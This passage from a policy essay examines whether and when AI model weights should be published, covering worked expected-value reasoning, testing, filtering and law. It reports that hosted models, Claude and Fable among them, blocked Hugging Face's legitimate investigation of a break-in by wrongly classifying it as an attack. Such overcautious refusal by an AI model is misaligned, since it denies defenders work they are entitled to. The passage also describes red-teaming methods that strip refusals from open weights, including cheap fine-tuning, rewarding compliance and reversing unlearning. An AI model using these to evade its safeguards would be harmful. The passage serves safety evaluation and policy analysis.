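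Usage figures support part of this. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. But most of this growth came before the directive, and Chinese models are also cheap and good. None of these figures compares usage just before and just after 12 June, so they don't measure how many customers left because of the shutdown.

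The objection also matters more for some users than for others. A German bank that moves from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 costs Anthropic money, but it was never likely to attack anyone. A hacker who makes the same move gets a weaker model, at least for a few months, and permanently escapes Anthropic's monitoring. In a CSIS article, the former export official William Reinsch argues that neither side of this old debate is right. He says supporters of strict controls ignore the foreign alternatives they encourage, while those who want to sell everywhere ignore how much will end up in China and Russia anyway.

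## What should have to be shown before weights are published?

Police can seize an illegal rifle, but they can't seize every copy of published weights, so the risk has to be dealt with before publication. Unless an equally capable model is already free to download, a developer should have to show that an attacker who removes the safeguards and retrains the model still can't get seriously dangerous help from it. No test can prove this completely, which is a good reason to host a powerful model for a while before publishing its weights. But waiting is much less useful if someone else is about to publish an equally capable model.

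### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Development is hard to undo, but people who leave the area alone this year can still develop it next year. If they expect to learn more in the meantime, waiting has extra value because they can act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher showed that this is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

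The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, with a 10 per cent chance that the model turns out to be dangerous and does harm worth 150 in the second. The expected value of publishing now is

10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 5

The developer could instead host the model during the first period and see what people manage to do with it. Hosting yields only 8, since some users need their own copy. If no danger appears, the developer publishes in the second period and the benefit is 10. If danger does appear, the developer withdraws the model and gets nothing more:

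8 + (0.9 × 10) = 17

Waiting loses 2 in the first period and an average of 1 in the second, but it avoids an expected harm of 15. It is therefore worth 12 more than publishing now, even though the model is probably harmless.

Now suppose there is a probability q that a rival will publish an equal model whatever the developer does. If that happens, attackers can use the rival's model and the developer's caution prevents nothing. The value of waiting falls to

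17 − 15q

Publishing now is still worth 5, so it becomes the better choice once q passes 0.8. This assumes that two dangerous models do no more harm than one, and that the rival's model doesn't reduce the benefits of the developer's own.

The two sides of the open-weights debate disagree partly about these numbers. Supporters of publication tend to think that q is high and that hosting is a poor substitute for having the file. If hosting yields 4 instead of 8, publishing is the better choice once q exceeds 0.53. People who want more caution tend to think the harm could be much larger. If the harm is 300 instead of 150, publishing is better only once q exceeds 0.9.

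They also disagree about how much anyone would learn by waiting. If hosting reveals a real danger only half the time, waiting is worth 10 − 7.5q, and publishing is the better choice once q exceeds two-thirds. Waiting is worth more when tests are better at detecting danger.

The right value of q depends on how long the developer waits. Since open-weight models have recently trailed hosted ones by four to seven months, a rival is unlikely to publish a model as good as the best one within a few weeks, but very likely to do so within two years. So a leading developer has a much better case for waiting a few months than for waiting indefinitely.

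Developers also affect one another's q. If each of five developers expects the other four to publish, each has a reason to publish, and all five do as the others expected. A rule that made all of them wait for a test would lower q for each.

### Testing the version an attacker would have

A common safety test puts harmful requests to a model and counts how often it refuses. But once the weights are published, anyone can remove the refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who stripped the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that tests of the original model are a poor guide to the versions other people will make from it. The developer should therefore remove the refusals itself and measure what the model can do without them.

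A skilled attacker may also train the model in the dangerous subject or connect it to useful software. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers try these attacks before release, because ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

Test results depend heavily on the attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that developers often don't specify this attacker. He wants them to state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins. Otherwise two teams may disagree about whether a model is safe because one imagined a student with a laptop and the other imagined a funded group with a year to work on the attack.

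A developer publishing weights should usually assume a capable attacker, because an expert can pass an improved version of the model to people who couldn't have made it. Those people would still lack the expert's laboratory and laboratory experience.

Testers also have to allow for tools that don't exist yet, because someone may write better software for letting the same model browse the web, run programs and keep track of a long task. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest whenever they change a model's training, tools or method of release. A company that hosts a model can also retest it when outsiders invent a new tool, and withdraw it if the result is bad. After publication, a bad result can only serve as a warning, so a model that narrowly passes should stay hosted.

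Even a careful test can't rule out danger. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that in February 2026 Anthropic admitted it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still offer the model and monitor its use, but it couldn't have monitored that use if it had published the weights.

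### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build an equal one from scratch.

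The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

For biology, they gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on expert questions and laboratory procedures. They had another model insert mistakes into some of the procedures, then rewarded gpt-oss for finding them. For hacking, they used 264 exercises from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

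The main comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. It outscored human experts on written questions about creating biological threats, but the experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

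The extra training in hacking made little difference. The altered model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The altered model often failed because it managed its time badly or gave up too soon, which training on hacking exercises did little to fix. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts to reach a 75 per cent success rate on professional-level exercises. Someone searching published code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but an intruder who did so on a live network would probably attract attention.

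OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached High in either subject. OpenAI then published the weights.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, but it may still have understated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and used simple software to let the model work on its own. They also did not train the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. Most of their tests used harmless tasks in place of real attacks. Although SecureBio ran some of the tests, OpenAI set the pass mark and decided whether its own model had met it.

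The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a whole simulated network attack. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Dangerous compared with what?

OpenAI also had to consider marginal risk, the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already make possible. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so withholding gpt-oss would have denied attackers very little. This is like setting q to 1 in the earlier example, because the other model is already out.

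Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models the way they retrained gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

Low marginal risk is a good argument for publishing a model when people can already get an equal one, but not when the new model is slightly better, because small improvements add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose a model that scores 60 on some test can help a novice build a weapon, and the best open-weight model scores 50. If five developers in turn each publish a model that scores 2 points higher than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, but the fifth model can help a novice build a weapon. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider absolute risk, meaning how dangerous the model is regardless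 of what else is available.

A developer that compares its model with a hosted one should consider what an attacker could get from the hosted model with its filters and monitoring in place. If every developer may match whatever is already public, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. A fixed limit would prevent this until somebody published a model above it. After that, withholding an equally capable model would achieve little, but there would still be a case for withholding a more capable one.

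### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could pass these tests more easily by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker would then have to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work fairly well for removing a whole field of science or engineering, but less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. One method used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents. It is unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, because exploiting a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as fixing it.

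OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data did not achieve much. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction. Half of a large biology collection may be enough to learn from.

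A more precise filter might remove dangerous passages and keep the rest of each document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026) applies filtering to individual tokens. It also suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered hosted model and give trusted users a full one. The company could add the missing knowledge to a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an attacker would find this expensive. A developer of open weights could similarly publish only the filtered version.

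Training two large models separately would be expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead put each dangerous subject in a removable part of one model. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, plus smaller collections on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of these four subjects had its own module, a small set of extra weights.

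For virology papers, the training program always adjusted the virology module but adjusted the shared weights only about half the time. Much of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in the module, and deleting the module removed most of that ability. Retraining the model in virology was then about as hard as training one that had never been trained on the papers. It was much harder than retraining models that had undergone unlearning, a technique that tries to remove knowledge of a subject after training.

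The method produced five versions of a model in one training run, where filtering would have needed five. Roland and colleagues also found that the method kept working in larger models, but their largest had 5 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Their simulated attacker retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, roughly the text of a few novels. They expect that an attacker with much more material could recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.

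*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) adapts the idea to models that are already trained and that use experts, as K3 does. The developer adds new experts, moves dangerous knowledge into them and deletes them before publishing the file. A light round of unlearning then cleans up what remains in the other weights. That last step may be a weakness, because attackers are good at reversing unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples brought back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

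Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove while leaving the knowledge in the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can still defeat such protections within minutes. Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make removal a lot of work.

Filtering can't stop someone from giving a model dangerous papers to read, either. A model that has never seen a virology paper may still follow one it finds through a web search. Developers should therefore test a filtered model with a browser, as OpenAI did, before they claim that filtering has made it safe to publish.

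### The case for publishing

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is Microsoft's industry letter of 24 July against prohibiting open weights. Its signatories include Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They argue that hosted models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Public weights let many more researchers look for problems and work on safeguards. Customers also keep control of their data and can't lose access because a supplier changes its mind.

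The best evidence for their view is Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to investigate a break-in at the company. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Claude Opus and Fable were among the hosted models that had blocked this work, because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. A hosting company could make exceptions for trusted defenders, but the defenders would need permission first, perhaps during an emergency.

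The comparison with open-source software supports the signatories' case less than they suggest. When someone finds a flaw in a published program, honest users install the corrected version and become safer. Correcting a published model does much less good, because attackers can keep the old version. Zhang also notes that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard all of them. Zhang adds that in early polling, experts leaned towards thinking AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

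Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that if governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to less supervised AI, including unofficial copies and providers outside Western regulation. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the chips that AI models normally need. Elsewhere, an organisation may have to choose between running a small open-weight model and sending its data abroad.

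Gomes supports this with examples of people evading other restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that evasion is common, but they don't show how many people obeyed the rules. He is more convincing when he argues that restrictions would work better alongside cheap, monitored access, because ordinary users would have less reason to evade them.

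Kristian Stout, writing in Truth on the Market about the trade dispute over Chinese models, wants governments to focus on companies that provide access to models. These companies can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests, so they can often stop misuse more cheaply than anyone else. He would leave published weights alone because defenders need them too. Cheap local models could check billions of devices for fraudulent emails and signs of intrusion. Most owners of those devices will never pay $200 a month for a leading hosted model.

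Stout's approach suits people who use a hosting company and the distillation campaigns that American officials complain about. But nobody sees the accounts or requests of an attacker who runs the model at home. His approach is therefore safe only if models that people can run privately aren't very dangerous, which someone has to test before the weights are published.

### The case for testing first

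Amodei wants the government to require tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether the developer plans to host it or publish the weights. In the July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he says the tests should cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He would use the results to judge whether open-weight models are more dangerous, and he thinks research such as that on removable modules may make them safer.

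This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse him of wanting a ban, but a weaker one to the charge that rules would protect large companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including David Sacks, made this charge after both companies warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI signed the industry letter two days after that report, so companies don't fall neatly into two opposing groups.

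According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied to the charge in August by saying that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models. An exemption based on a model's ability makes more sense here than one based on revenue, since a small company's weights are as easy to copy as a large company's.

Giving hosted and open-weight models the same test also leaves open what result should count as a pass. Testers should test each model in the condition in which an attacker could get it, because leaving safeguards on underestimates what an attacker could do with published weights, and removing them ignores real protection on a hosted model. The same weights might then pass for hosting and fail for publication. Developers can do less about a mistaken pass once the weights are public, which justifies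 the difference even though developers of open-weight models may find it unfair. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend stricter limits for models whose weights will be public.

Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. In the earlier example, a test that bound only American developers would leave q high, because a Chinese company could still publish an equal model. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because they would endanger it too. But no such agreement exists, and the American tests are voluntary and exempt open weights for now.

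A tiered approach would give developers options between full publication and none. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers should open a model further only if they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. The report points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework.

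Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, report that security partners tested the model in controlled settings before Z.ai offered wider access online. They say the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to the "host first" choice in the example. Yet in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could cheaply turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. A staged release gives a developer time to learn about a model, but the developer still has to decide in advance what result would make it keep the weights private.

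Toh and Jain would have regulators make that decision instead of developers. Regulators would assign models to tiers, with open weights for learning, tighter conditions for more capable research models, and no public downloads of the most powerful ones. This would avoid the pressure on companies to pass their own products. But independent defenders could not have their own copies of the best models, so the regulator would need a quick way to approve these defenders for hosted access.

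### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act already makes some developers of open-weight models assess them for severe risks. According to Gomes, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned American export rule. Tse and colleagues write that developers of such models must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, even if they release the models under an open licence.

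The Act requires much less of developers whose open models don't pose systemic risk. Article 53 exempts them from most of the technical documentation if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail. Özcan and colleagues explain that because developers can't easily monitor published models, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who use or adapt the model. But the Act doesn't set a test score above which a developer must keep the weights private.

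A threshold based on computing power can also miss dangerous models, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The Act also does little about people who alter a model later. They take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count. Someone who removes the refusals from a published model in ten minutes would probably have no duty to test the result before sharing it.
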